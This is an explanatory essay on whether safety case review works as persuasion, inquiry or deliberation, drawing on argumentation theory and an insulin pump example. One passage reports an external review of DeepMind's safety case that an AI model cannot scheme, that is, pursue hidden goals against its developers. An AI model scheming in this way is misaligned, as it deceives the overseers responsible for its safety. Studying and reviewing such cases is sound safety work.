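# Safety case review as persuasion, inquiry or deliberation

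## Safety cases, their review and the idea of a dialogue type

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice grew out of industrial accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before safety cases, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), companies mostly showed that a plant or railway was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. Critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of the system as a whole. The paper proposes using safety cases for the most capable AI systems too.

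A safety case has four parts. The claims state what the developer wants others to accept. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claims. The context fixes the conditions under which all of this holds. (Buhl and colleagues say "objectives" for the top-level claims and "scope" for the context.)

The context in a safety case determines what its claims cover. In Hawkins's sample case for an insulin infusion pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the context defines each term. "Pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). "Routine use" means use as the user's guide describes, so the case gives no assurance to a hospital that uses the pump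 in some other way.

Hawkins notes that most safety arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes the claim probable but cannot make it certain. Buhl and colleagues presume that the system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

### Who reviews a safety case, and what they can decide

The developer puts the safety case forward, though several parties can share the work. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024), a contractor often writes and maintains the case, a named person on the ministry's project team owns it, and the future users of the equipment contribute to it.

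A reviewer is anyone who examines the case, whether a regulator, an independent assessor or an internal board. Hawkins counts as independent anyone who took no active part in developing the case, including people from the same company. That is a fairly weak requirement, since a colleague may want the product launched as much as its designers do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets a stricter one, recommending outside review to counter developers' confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. In that study, outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, roughly of pursuing hidden goals against its developers' wishes, and found "important gaps and shortcomings". Researchers have also tried language models as reviewers. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reviewed a safety case for an infusion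 pump, flagged that the claim about preventing overinfusion had no supporting evidence, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews safety cases for real infusion pumps. It asks manufacturers to submit a safety case as part of the approval process, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) describes the request as a strong recommendation.

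In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make a "go/no go" choice. Sometimes the reviewer and the decision-maker are the same body. The British guidance allows for more than these two outcomes. Officials can approve a safety case, or proceed with caveats that restrict use of the equipment until better information arrives. A safety case may also conclude that the system is not safe enough. ASEMS calls this a valid outcome and leaves it to the Duty Holder, the person who answers for operating the equipment, to decide whether to use the system anyway. Later evidence can lead to a system being changed or taken out of service. The guidance therefore separates the question of whether a system is safe from the question of whether to use it, and different people may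 answer them.

### The insulin pump

A small published example makes it easier to see what a reviewer has to deal with. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, take a portable insulin pump from a software engineering textbook by Ian Sommerville. The pump reads a blood sugar sensor, computes how much insulin the patient needs and drives a micro pump that delivers the dose automatically. The hazard analysis gives eight hazards:

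1. insulin overdose
2. insulin underdose
3. power failure from an exhausted battery
4. electrical interference with other medical equipment
5. parts of the machine breaking off in the body
6. infection from introducing the machine
7. poor contact of the sensor and actuator
8. allergic reaction to the materials or the insulin

The safety argument has eight premises, each stating that the developer has addressed one hazard, and it concludes that the pump is acceptably safe to operate. Yuan and Kelly call this pattern an argument from hazard avoidance. Its general form has a single premise, that the developer has addressed all identified hazards. This does not cover hazards nobody has identified, so all eight premises could be true of a pump that harms patients through a ninth hazard. Hawkins's sample case runs into this problem. Its hazard log starts with low blood sugar, high blood sugar and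 infection. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals allergic reactions to the materials, the eighth hazard on Yuan and Kelly's list. Yuan and Kelly provide critical questions with each argument pattern to help reviewers probe such weak points.

Yuan and Kelly also sketch some of the evidence for the top-level argument. For overdose, a formal verification (a mathematical proof that the program conforms to its specification) shows that a single dose will never exceed a limit called maxDose, and 400 tests produced no dose above it. Neither result helps if the specification has the wrong limit, and they say explicitly that conforming to a specification does not make a system safe. Redundant batteries support the claim that power failure is unlikely. For the pump as a whole, the evidence is 1,000 person-hours of validation testing (tests under working conditions) and a statement that the testers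 followed a published standard. They give no specific evidence for interference, broken parts or allergy. The fragments illustrate patterns of reasoning and are not enough to approve a pump.

### Dialogue games and commitment

A manufacturer that submits this argument can expect questions, and its answers will lead to more questions. The philosopher Charles Hamblin formalized such exchanges as dialogue games in his book *Fallacies* (1970). The rules of a dialogue game fix which moves each player may make, in what order, and how each move changes the player's commitments.

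*Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) explains one of Hamblin's games in detail. Two players, White and Black, take turns. A player may assert a statement, withdraw one, ask whether the other player holds certain statements true, ask "Why A?", or ask the other to resolve a contradiction. Each player has a commitment store, a running public record of the statements the player has accepted. A player becomes committed to a statement by making it, by agreeing when the other player makes it, or by accepting other statements from which it clearly follows.

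Commitment in this sense need not match belief. An engineer may privately doubt the pump's battery and still be committed to the claim that it is adequate, because they signed a document containing that claim. A reviewer can therefore hold a company to its claims without guessing what anyone there really thinks. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, adds a "dark side" of the store for commitments that a person has never stated but that others can reasonably infer from the person's general position or conduct. The unstated assumptions in a safety case are similar, and Hawkins thinks independent reviewers are especially good at finding them.

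The "Why A?" move matters most for safety review. In Walton's restatement of Hamblin's rule, the other player's possible replies are to assert A again, to give up commitment to A, or to offer a statement B together with the conditional "if B, then A". Suppose a reviewer asks why the manufacturer thinks it has dealt with battery failure. The manufacturer may repeat the claim, drop it, or say that the pump has redundant batteries and that a pump with redundant batteries is unlikely to lose power. Walton notes that this is laxer than the usual rule, which requires anyone who makes a claim to defend or withdraw it when challenged. He also replaces Hamblin's strictly deductive logic with one that allows rules to have exceptions. Safety arguments need that change because two batteries from the same bad batch may fail together.

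### Types of dialogue

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues systematically by purpose, which Hamblin had not done, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Their classification is now the standard one in argumentation theory. A dialogue type is a model of conversation defined by the situation that starts it, the participants' individual goals, and the goal they share. The table follows the version in Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*.

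| Dialogue type | Initial situation | Participants' own goals | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | Persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | Need for proof | Find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a hypothesis, or show that the evidence does not settle it |
| Deliberation | Dilemma or practical choice | Coordinate goals and actions | Decide on the best available course of action |

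In a persuasion dialogue, each side tries to win the other's acceptance and must argue from premises that the other already accepts or will come to accept. In an inquiry, people work together to find out whether a stated claim is true, and in a deliberation they work together to find out what to do.

Walton and Krabbe's classification has three more types:

- In information-seeking, one party has information that the other lacks and wants.
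- In negotiation, parties with conflicting interests bargain towards a settlement both can live with.
- In a quarrel, which Walton calls eristic dialogue, people hit out at each other verbally and may bring a deeper grievance into the open.

Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons added discovery dialogue in 2001. Its participants look for a hypothesis worth testing and do not know at the start what it will be.

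The last two columns of the table differ because people join conversations for different reasons. Walton credits Krabbe with observing that some participants only want to distract the others or waste their time. A manufacturer might likewise enter an inquiry caring only about its launch date. The inquiry would still be an attempt to find out whether the pump is safe, and the other participants could fairly complain if the manufacturer obstructed it.

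These types are normative models of how a certain kind of conversation should go, and real conversations fit them only in part. Walton reports a study of 30 consultations between doctors and patients with hemophilia, a bleeding disorder. The researchers found at least one deliberation in 80% of the consultations. Some of these lacked an opening or closing stage, which the researchers treated as something for the doctors to improve. That is a sensible use of a model, but it assumes that deliberation was the right one. When a safety review fits a type badly, the review may be defective, or it may be a different kind of dialogue.

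### Stages and the burden of proof

Walton divides every dialogue into three stages. In the opening stage, the participants agree on the type of dialogue and its goal. In the argumentation stage they make their moves, and in the closing stage they establish whether they have reached the goal.

In some types of dialogue, including persuasion and inquiry, the opening stage also sets a burden of proof, which Walton writes as a set {*P*, *T*, *S*}. *P* is the set of participants, *T* is the claim that a designated participant must prove or cast into doubt, and *S* is the standard of proof. The familiar standards come from law. Most civil cases use the preponderance of evidence, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The burden set at the opening stage is "global",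 meaning that it stays in force until the closing stage. "Local" burdens come and go during the dialogue as participants make particular claims and others challenge them. There is no global burden if nobody has a thesis to prove or cast into doubt.

Yuan and Kelly do not write out such a set for the insulin pump. On a natural reading, *P* contains the manufacturer and the reviewer, the manufacturer has the duty to prove, and *T* is the claim that the pump is acceptably safe to operate. *S*, the standard of proof, is harder to fill in. It is how sure the reviewer must be that the risk is low enough. ALARP belongs to *T* because it defines how low the risk must be, which is part of what "acceptably safe" means. The same distinction applies to Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case, which limits the risk to a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.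 Two reviewers could both accept that limit and still disagree about the system, because one wants the claim to be more likely true than not and the other wants it proved beyond reasonable doubt.

### The missing challenger

Yuan and Kelly brought this theory to safety engineering because engineers had good notations for drawing safety arguments as diagrams of claims and evidence, but these gave little help to anyone who wanted to attack the argument. A successful review, they write, needs someone to develop and defend the argument and someone to challenge it, and "too often, the latter part is missing". They cite an earlier article by Kelly for this, so the claim rests on an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a survey. It fits the best-known failure in the field. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all fourteen people aboard died, Charles Haddon-Cave's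 inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

British defence policy already called for people to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". Yuan and Kelly quote these words from a defence standard, and ASEMS still uses them. Fourteen years after Yuan and Kelly, Hawkins found that engineers generally left the search for challenges to reviewers, who started once the safety case was complete. He wants developers to challenge their own argument at every step and independent reviewers to come in afterwards, and he likens the process to a "conversation" between developer and challenger.

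Yuan and Kelly proposed that safety review adopt "a suitable dialogue model", citing Walton and Krabbe, to keep criticisms and responses fair and reasonable. Software would record the moves and commitments of both sides, and the record would serve as assurance evidence. They also hoped to build a software agent that could advise users on strategy. But argumentation theory had produced many dialogue models, and the 2011 paper leaves open which one to select or develop for safety review. The choice affects what evidence a party should disclose. On Walton's account, a party to a persuasion dialogue presents only the information that helps its own side, while an inquiry should consider all the relevant evidence before it closes. A pump manufacturer that withholds a test result that weakens its case would therefore break the rules of inquiry but not those of persuasion.

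## How to tell which kind of dialogue a review is

People in a safety review need a way to tell which type of dialogue they are in. Persuasion and deliberation are especially easy to confuse. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) uses two invented conversations about where to eat dinner to show the difference.

### Two conversations about dinner

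Jane, Harry and George are in a strange city. They can go to the Thai Palace, to an Italian restaurant called La Zingara, or to Nosh, which serves fast food. Each of them has a private rule for what makes a restaurant acceptable. Harry wants Thai food, Jane wants good, healthy food, and George wants the cheapest place where the food is good.

In the first conversation Jane asks where they should eat, and Harry proposes the Thai Palace, which he then has to argue for. George objects that it is far away, which for him means an expensive cab ride. Jane remarks that Italian food is healthy, and Harry learns from this that health matters to her. He answers that Thai food has lots of vegetables, and that a $15 meal plus a $10 cab ride costs no more than the $25 meal at La Zingara. This satisfies both George and Jane, and they go to the Thai Palace.

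The second conversation opens with the same question, but this time Harry mentions the Thai Palace only as a possibility. The others mention Nosh and La Zingara, and all three bring up things that might matter, such as price, distance, wine and atmosphere. They choose La Zingara using a rule that none of them had at the start: good food, atmosphere and wine, at a place they can reach without a cab.

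The people, their tastes and the facts about the restaurants are the same in both conversations, yet the group eats in a different place each time. Atkinson and her colleagues wrote both scripts, so the example shows how this could happen but not how often it does. They draw four contrasts from it.

| | Persuasion | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Conflict: one party already backs an option | Uncertainty: nobody has committed to an option |
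| Roles | Unequal: a proponent faces one or more opponents | Equal at the start |
| Decision rule | Private: opponents may insist on their own criteria | Public: the participants build it as they talk |
| Information | One side supplies it and the other asks for it | Everyone supplies it and asks for it |

In safety work, a rule can be "private" even if it is published, as regulators' criteria often are. It is private in the sense that it belongs to one party and the other cannot change it by arguing. A manufacturer can argue that its pump meets the ALARP standard, but it cannot expect the regulator to adopt an easier standard just because they are talking.

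### Why wording and subject matter mislead

George says in both conversations that the Thai Palace is in the east end and quite far away. In the persuasion dialogue, he is revealing a condition of his own that Harry has to meet. In the deliberation, he is suggesting that distance or cost might go into the shared rule, and the others are free to leave it out. For Atkinson and colleagues, the real difference between the types of dialogue is this effect on what speakers commit themselves to.

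A reviewer who says that nobody has tested the insulin pump next to other medical equipment could be engaged in persuasion or deliberation, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. In a persuasion dialogue, the manufacturer must answer the objection, and the reviewer should drop it if the answer is good. In a deliberation, the reviewer is suggesting that the decision should take electrical interference into account. The two parties may sincerely disagree about which kind of dialogue they are having.

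Similarly, a mathematical proof can be part of either inquiry or persuasion without a line of it changing. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) discusses Erik Krabbe's classification, in which people who think up a proof together are engaged in inquiry, and someone who presents a proof in a journal is engaged in persuasion.

Subject matter alone does not show which kind of dialogue a review is, because an argument about actions can be persuasion as well as deliberation. Walton seems to have held in 1998 that persuasion could not be about actions, but in 2006 he classified a dispute over whether tipping is a good policy as persuasion. Atkinson and colleagues accept the later view. They list eight topics from the website Debatepedia, including whether colleges should ban fraternities and whether there should be a worldwide ban on driftnets. All eight concern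 actions, but the people debating them online cannot take those actions, so Atkinson and colleagues classify the debates as persuasion about action.

This gives a quick way to rule out deliberation, because people who cannot make a decision are not deliberating about it. Being able to make the decision does not prove that they are deliberating. Jane, Harry and George could choose a restaurant in both conversations, and the first was still persuasion.

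Atkinson and colleagues separate inquiry from deliberation by direction of fit, an idea they borrow from the philosopher John Searle. In inquiry, people reason about what is true and try to fit their beliefs to the world, whereas in deliberation they reason about what to do and try to make the world fit their desires. Persuasion can have either direction of fit.

The claim that a pump is acceptably safe combines a factual question about how often the pump will give an overdose with the question of how often is too often. The answer to the second question depends on what people want and, under ALARP, also on what further precautions would cost. If everyone accepts a limit before the review starts, only the factual question remains open and the review can be an inquiry. If they are still arguing about the limit, at least part of the review is deliberation about what to do.

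### A procedure for classifying a review

Together these tests give a workable procedure, though Atkinson and colleagues did not design theirs for safety reviews. The steps below are ordered for convenience.

1. Pick out a single exchange: who is talking to whom, and about which question. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, mention a discussion about whether to build a nuclear reactor, during which the participants consult experts on whether reactors are safe. The discussion and the consultation need separate labels.
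2. Ask whether the participants can take the decision between them. If they cannot, the exchange is not a deliberation.
3. Ask what would complete the exchange. It could be a finding about the system or a choice about what to do with it.
4. Ask whether one party arrived backing an answer that another party does not accept. If so, the exchange is probably persuasion, whether it concerns a fact or an action. If not, it is an inquiry when the participants want a finding and a deliberation when they have a choice to make.
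5. Check the result against what people do. Look at whose criteria count, who supplies the information, and whether anyone may argue against their own side.

On its own, the fourth step would classify almost every review as persuasion, because developers nearly always arrive claiming that their system is safe. The last check in step five helps with this. According to *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024), a participant in a persuasion dialogue cannot attack their own argument, whereas an inquiry should allow it because its aim is to find the truth.

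In an inquiry, a manufacturer can report a problem with its own evidence and leave it unresolved. Raising an objection only to rebut it is not a sign of inquiry, since any good advocate does that. If the manufacturer would lose its approval by admitting a serious doubt, the review is probably persuasion, even if the invitation letter calls it a joint investigation.

The procedure departs from Walton and Krabbe's original grid in one respect. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) explains that the grid classifies a conflict as negotiation when the parties want to end it with a practical settlement. But negotiators trade concessions, so a regulator that simply applies its criteria when deciding whether to license a pump is not negotiating, even though the dispute might fit the grid's definition. It would be negotiating if it offered to accept a shorter trial in return for a smaller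 launch.

### Four reviewers of the same pump

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British professional network. Its Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) covers safety cases and similar arguments about other properties, such as security. It names regulators, independent assessors, customers and users as possible reviewers, and includes members of the public among the stakeholders. It does not sort these groups by type of dialogue, so the classifications below are inferences from the tests.

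A licensing regulator alone decides whether to grant a licence. The manufacturer has to convince the regulator, by the regulator's criteria, that it should. Most of the information flows in one direction. This is persuasion about an action, granting the licence, and it will usually include persuasion about facts. The classification would change if the pump were so new that the regulator and manufacturer were still working out together what standard should apply, even though the regulator would keep the final say.

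An independent assessor who only advises cannot make the decision, so the assessor and the manufacturer are not deliberating. If the assessor starts without a view and both of them look for evidence on either side, they are conducting an inquiry. If the assessor instead receives a finished safety case and sends comments, which the manufacturer answers one by one until the assessor has no more, the dialogue is persuasion, even if the assessor is open-minded. The assessor's recommendation to the decision-maker belongs to a separate dialogue, in which the assessor has to do the convincing.

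An internal release board has the authority to decide what to do. Walton and Macagno, following Walton and Krabbe, list the board meeting as a subtype of deliberation. That label fits if the members decide together how much weight to give safety, delay and patients' needs. It still fits if a safety officer insists on one condition, because Atkinson and colleagues let any participant in a deliberation make a criterion essential by defending it, as when one diner has a train to catch. But if the product team argues for launch and the board only checks the case against a fixed list, the board is acting much like an internal regulator, and the meeting is persuasion.

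Public commenters are harder to classify. Someone who asks an agency not to approve the pump until the alarm is louder cannot make the decision themselves. They have to convince an agency that applies its own criteria, so this is persuasion with the commenter as proponent. Yet Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, classify public consultation as deliberation, because it helps to identify which options have public support and to move towards a consensus.

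That is hard to reconcile with the 2013 test, even though Atkinson and Bench-Capon worked on both papers. The most likely explanation is that they had a different exchange in mind in each. An agency that asks the public what should matter before settling on a proposal lets other people help build the decision rule. A comment on a finished proposal does much less to shape that rule. A commenter can therefore suggest new criteria in the first case, but in the second should argue from the criteria the agency already accepts.

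### What definitions of a safety case suggest

Official definitions are another clue. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group compares several and suspects that many of them encourage bias. Scott and Krombolz's definition requires a "convincing and valid argument" that the claims about a system are justified. The UK's Military Aviation Authority wants a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and the Civil Aviation Authority wants enough argument and evidence to demonstrate adequate safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for documents that describe a site's risks and the reasonably practicable measures against them. It apparently does not require the documents to say that the site is safe, and the working group presumes that the licence holder draws that conclusion after reading them.

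These words suggest different types of dialogue. "Convincing" suggests persuasion, because an argument has to convince somebody. "Valid" fits every type, because they all need conclusions that follow from their premises. "Compelling" could mean strong enough to win over a reader, which also suggests persuasion, but Hawkins uses it for safety cases whose developers look for ways in which the system may not be safe, which is closer to inquiry. The nuclear regulator's definition would suit an inquiry into the risks, or a deliberation that needs a description of them.

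The working group would like a safety case to argue, without bias, for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. The group quotes Nancy Leveson, a critic of current practice, who wanted certification to concentrate on showing that a system is unsafe. It replies that this might only replace a positive bias with a negative one. Like ASEMS, the group accepts that a safety case can succeed without establishing its top claim. This part of the guidance fits inquiry best, because a developer with such a case would have reported a legitimate result in an inquiry but failed to prove its thesis in a persuasion dialogue.

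The working group is less persuasive when it says that one balanced document and two opposing ones, a "safety case" and an "unsafe case", would serve equally well. It compares the use of opposing documents to a court, and Walton classifies a common-law trial as persuasion. Decision-makers might learn the same things either way, but the writers' duties would differ. The writer of an opposing document has a side to defend, while the writer of a balanced document has to look for evidence against their own conclusion.

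Definitions of a safety case are fairly weak evidence of which kind of dialogue a review is, because they describe the document rather than what people do with it. Statements about responsibility can also mislead. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* says that safety cases place the onus on the operator to identify and manage risks. The operator would have that duty even if nobody reviewed the safety case, so it is not a burden of proof.

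### Do the types differ in practice?

Kirchev and colleagues turned the two dinner conversations into a program called Diners' Discourse. It generates a persuasion dialogue and a deliberation side by side and shows what each speaker is committed to after every move. While writing it, they found that the 2013 rules let speakers make claims only about restaurants they found acceptable, so speakers had no way to object to a bad one. They added a move for objecting, which a safety review needs. They also added a move for putting a criterion into the shared rule, so that speakers could give ordinary reasons without changing the rule.

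The program passed all 125 automated tests its programmers wrote. These tests check that the program follows its rules, and the programmers fixed the sequence of moves in advance. The result shows that the distinction is precise enough to implement, but it gives no evidence about how people argue.

Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, recruited 314 students and paired each with someone who disagreed with them about capital punishment. Of the 157 pairs, 81 were first-year undergraduates. The other 76 were law students or doctoral students in science, whom the researchers counted as experienced arguers. The researchers randomly assigned each pair either to persuade each other or to seek consensus, and the pairs then argued by online chat. The researchers classified the moves in each conversation without knowing which instructions the pair had received.

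Pairs who sought consensus used a larger share of their moves to review progress (F = 8.02) and to qualify, accept or reject positions (F = 36.96). F compares variation between groups with variation within them. Both differences concern how a conversation closes, and both were significant at the 1% level. The second is not very surprising, since the researchers asked these pairs to agree.

Undergraduates who were trying to persuade also made more new claims than undergraduates seeking consensus, often without answering what their partner had just said. Felton and Crowell compare these conversations to quarrels. The experienced arguers made new claims at about the same rate whether they were told to persuade or to seek consensus. They were more likely than undergraduates to ask their partner to elaborate, establish the partner's commitments and restate the partner's argument.

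Engineers and regulators are presumably more like the experienced group. If so, calling a review an inquiry may change how it ends more than how its participants question each other. This conclusion is tentative because the study looked at students discussing one topic, and it did not measure whether anyone learned anything. The label "deliberation" is also misleading, since the experiment compares trying to win with trying to agree. By Atkinson and colleagues' test, none of these students was deliberating about whether to abolish or restore the death penalty, because none of them could do either.

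Felton and Crowell summarize earlier experiments that did look at learning, with conflicting results. Middle-school science students who sought consensus learned more and reasoned more critically than students who argued to persuade. In a later analysis, consensus-seekers were also more willing to revise their arguments after criticism. But Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz found that undergraduates in the persuasion group reasoned more critically and also behaved more competitively. Thiebach, Mayweg-Paus and Jucks found that people who aim for agreement may accept ideas without examining them. This last result should worry anyone who wants more cooperative safety reviews, because a reviewer who agrees too quickly provides little protection.

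Asking participants which type of dialogue they favour may not reveal much either. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* tried out a questionnaire on 189 people, then asked 286 American undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 100, statements about how they argue. Persuasion had clearly the highest mean rating, 82.39, while the ratings for deliberation, inquiry, negotiation and information-seeking did not differ significantly. Similar ratings do not prove that the students confused these types. However, the overall ranking roughly matched what Western cultures consider socially desirable, so some students may have described how they would like to argue. Another study found that people do not use inquiry and deliberation at all, though Walton questioned this finding in a commentary.

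### Objections to the typology

Some theorists would say that a safety review needs no classification because one model covers every argument. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, use the model of a critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion by reasonable means. Blair (2006), in *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, complains that they apply this model to argumentative texts of every kind. On their view, any safety review would be a disagreement between someone who asserts that the system is safe and someone who doubts it.

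Blair's counterexample is what he calls an epistemic investigation. Its participants want to know which of several plausible answers is best, and they need not hold any opinion at the start. They all look for arguments on both sides, and they may revise the possible answers. In a critical discussion, the burden of proof falls on whoever makes an assertion, and doubters have nothing to prove. In an epistemic investigation, an argument stands until somebody finds a weakness in it, but everyone has a duty to look for weaknesses.

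Blair argues that an undecided person holds neither of the two opposing opinions, so there is no disagreement to resolve. This answers anyone who defends the single model by saying that a person "in two minds" amounts to two people disagreeing. Blair seems right, since a reviewer who has not made up their mind about the pump neither supports nor opposes it.

Blair concedes that, within an investigation, the discussion of any one answer looks just like a critical discussion, in which one person puts forward a claim and another attacks it. He concludes that there is a special model for resolving disagreements and a more general one for any exchange of arguments for and against. A reader therefore cannot tell an inquiry from a persuasion dialogue from a few pages of objections and replies. The reader also needs to know what the participants are trying to achieve and whether they are free to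 change sides.

*About Old and New Dialectic* (Krabbe and van Laar, 2007) distinguishes activity types from normative models. An observer can recognize an activity type, such as adjudication, from its conventions, while theorists construct the models. More than one model may apply to the same conversation, and the choice depends largely on the analyst's interests. An analyst could therefore judge a licensing review by the standards of inquiry and find it one-sided.

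That would be a fair criticism of the licensing system, but not of a manufacturer that met all its requirements. The five-step procedure can identify what the participants have undertaken to do, but not whether they chose well. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that in formal settings the protocol should make the type of dialogue clear from the start, which would remove much of the need to infer it.

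Examination dialogue is also hard to categorize. In an academic exam, a job interview or the testing of an expert witness, the participants discuss a subject to determine whether one of them is good enough. Walton and Krabbe placed examination under inquiry in 1995. Walton later treated the job interview as information-seeking and the testing of experts as persuasion, and by 2006 he described examination as a compound of the two. These changes suggest that the boundaries between the categories are not very firm.

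Krabbe and van Laar propose dividing examination dialogues by the attitude of the person being examined. Someone who maintains that they deserve to pass is in a persuasion dialogue, while someone unsure of their abilities can join the examiner in an inquiry. They find a precursor in Aristotle's description of discussions in which a layperson questions a supposed expert and tries to refute them from their own answers.

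Safety reviewers are often in the layperson's position, because the developer knows the system better than they do. A regulator who asks the pump's designers why they chose a particular value for maxDose may want to learn the reason or to check whether they have one. A designer who admits to not knowing damages the company's case if the regulator is testing them, but helps everyone see where to look next if they are all trying to find out whether the limit is right.

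## Review as persuasion: the developer must win over a doubting reviewer

When a regulator tests a manufacturer in this way, the manufacturer has to convince the regulator. The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, traces this arrangement to major accidents, which showed how limited regulators' knowledge, resources and access were. The response was to shift the burden of proof onto companies.

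### What it takes to persuade a reviewer

Walton gives a four-part definition of rational persuasion. Party *a* rationally persuades party *b* to accept a claim *C* if and only if:

1. *b* does not yet accept *C*;
2. *a* presents an argument for *C* with premises *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ;
3. *b* accepts every one of these premises;
4. the argument is valid by the criteria the parties adopted at the opening stage.

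When all four conditions hold, *b* must either accept *C* or present further arguments against it. Once the dialogue reaches its closing stage, *b* must accept *C*.

In the insulin pump review, *b* is the regulator and *C* is the claim that the pump is acceptably safe. Most of the effort goes into meeting the third condition. The manufacturer offers eight premises, one for each hazard, and the regulator may well reject the one about the battery. If it does, the manufacturer has to support that premise with others, and support those in turn, until it reaches something the regulator accepts, such as a test record. If it never does, it has not persuaded the regulator, even if the pump is safe.

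Different reviewers may need different arguments for the same claim. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company presents an argument as a standard diagram because external auditors expect one. To convince its own safety engineers, the company also presents the argument as a Bayesian network, which can express degrees of doubt.

The fourth condition needs adjusting for safety work, because inductive arguments cannot be "valid" in the sense that the premises guarantee the conclusion. The parties have to agree on a weaker test, such as whether the premises make the claim probable enough to meet the standard of proof.

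None of the four conditions requires the premises to be true. If the manufacturer and the regulator both wrongly believe that maxDose is set at the right level, the manufacturer can still rationally persuade the regulator. A flawless persuasion dialogue can therefore end with a licence for a dangerous pump. Protecting patients depends on the regulator rejecting premises it has no good reason to accept.

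### "Why is your car safe?"

Walton illustrates persuasion with a conversation adapted from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), which surveys the rules that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed for such exchanges. In Prakken's original, Paul claims that his car is safe and Olga asks why. Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga concedes this but claims that the car is still not safe, and Paul asks why. She cites newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause. Paul agrees that the newspapers reported this but says they are unreliable about technology. Olga then objects that the car's maximum speed is very high, and Paul gives up his claim. In Walton's version, Paul keeps arguing by citing a favourable consumer magazine and pointing out that rapid acceleration sometimes helps a driver avoid an accident.

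Olga's first question commits her to nothing, but her concession that the car has an airbag does, so she cannot simply deny it later. When she claims that the car is *not* safe, she takes on a local burden of proof, and Paul is entitled to ask for her reasons. Similarly, a reviewer can ask why the pump's battery is adequate without giving the manufacturer an argument, but must give one when claiming that the battery will fail.

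Prakken's definitions make this asymmetry precise. A proponent of a topic *t* has a positive view of it, while an opponent need only doubt it. Let *t* be the claim that the pump is acceptably safe, and let *C*ₘ and *C*ᵣ be the commitments of the manufacturer and the reviewer when the dialogue ends. If the manufacturer wins, *t* is in *C*ₘ, and if the reviewer wins, *t* is not in *C*ᵣ. The reviewer can therefore win without adding "not *t*" to *C*ᵣ, that is, without proving or even asserting that the pump is dangerous.

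The global burden stays with the manufacturer throughout, just as the burden of persuasion stays with one side in a common-law trial. Local burdens are more controversial. One of Walton and Krabbe's formal systems requires a party whose assertion is challenged to give at least one argument for it in its next move. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford question whether every claim needs such a burden, since a party that ignores a challenge already risks failing to persuade. Walton replies that the burden is useful when an audience is judging the debate, because a party that cannot defend its claims looks weak to that audience.

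His reply works well for a review in which an assessor questions the manufacturer and a separate board decides. It is weaker when the regulator both asks the questions and decides, since the manufacturer's only penalty for not answering is then that the regulator remains unconvinced.

### Which challenges the developer must answer

Prakken adopts Lauri Carlson's principle that an utterance is appropriate if it furthers the goal of the dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue about safety, the goal is to settle whether the initial claim holds up. Several kinds of challenge clearly further that goal.

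- **Asking for reasons.** The reviewer may ask "why?" about any claim in the safety case.
- **Rebutting.** The reviewer offers evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a report that this pump gave a patient an overdose.
- **Undercutting.** The reviewer accepts the evidence but argues that it does not support the conclusion. The 400 dose tests may all have taken place, for example, but with the same blood sugar reading.
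- **Pointing out an inconsistency.** One challenge in Hawkins's sample case is that the design document may not match the pump as manufactured. If so, the safety case is about a device that nobody is selling.

Safety engineers call such reasons for doubt "defeaters". The reviewer may also move to a new objection when an old one becomes hard to defend, as Olga did. But a reviewer who accepts the premises and the reasoning, and has no further objection, must concede, even if they still feel uneasy.

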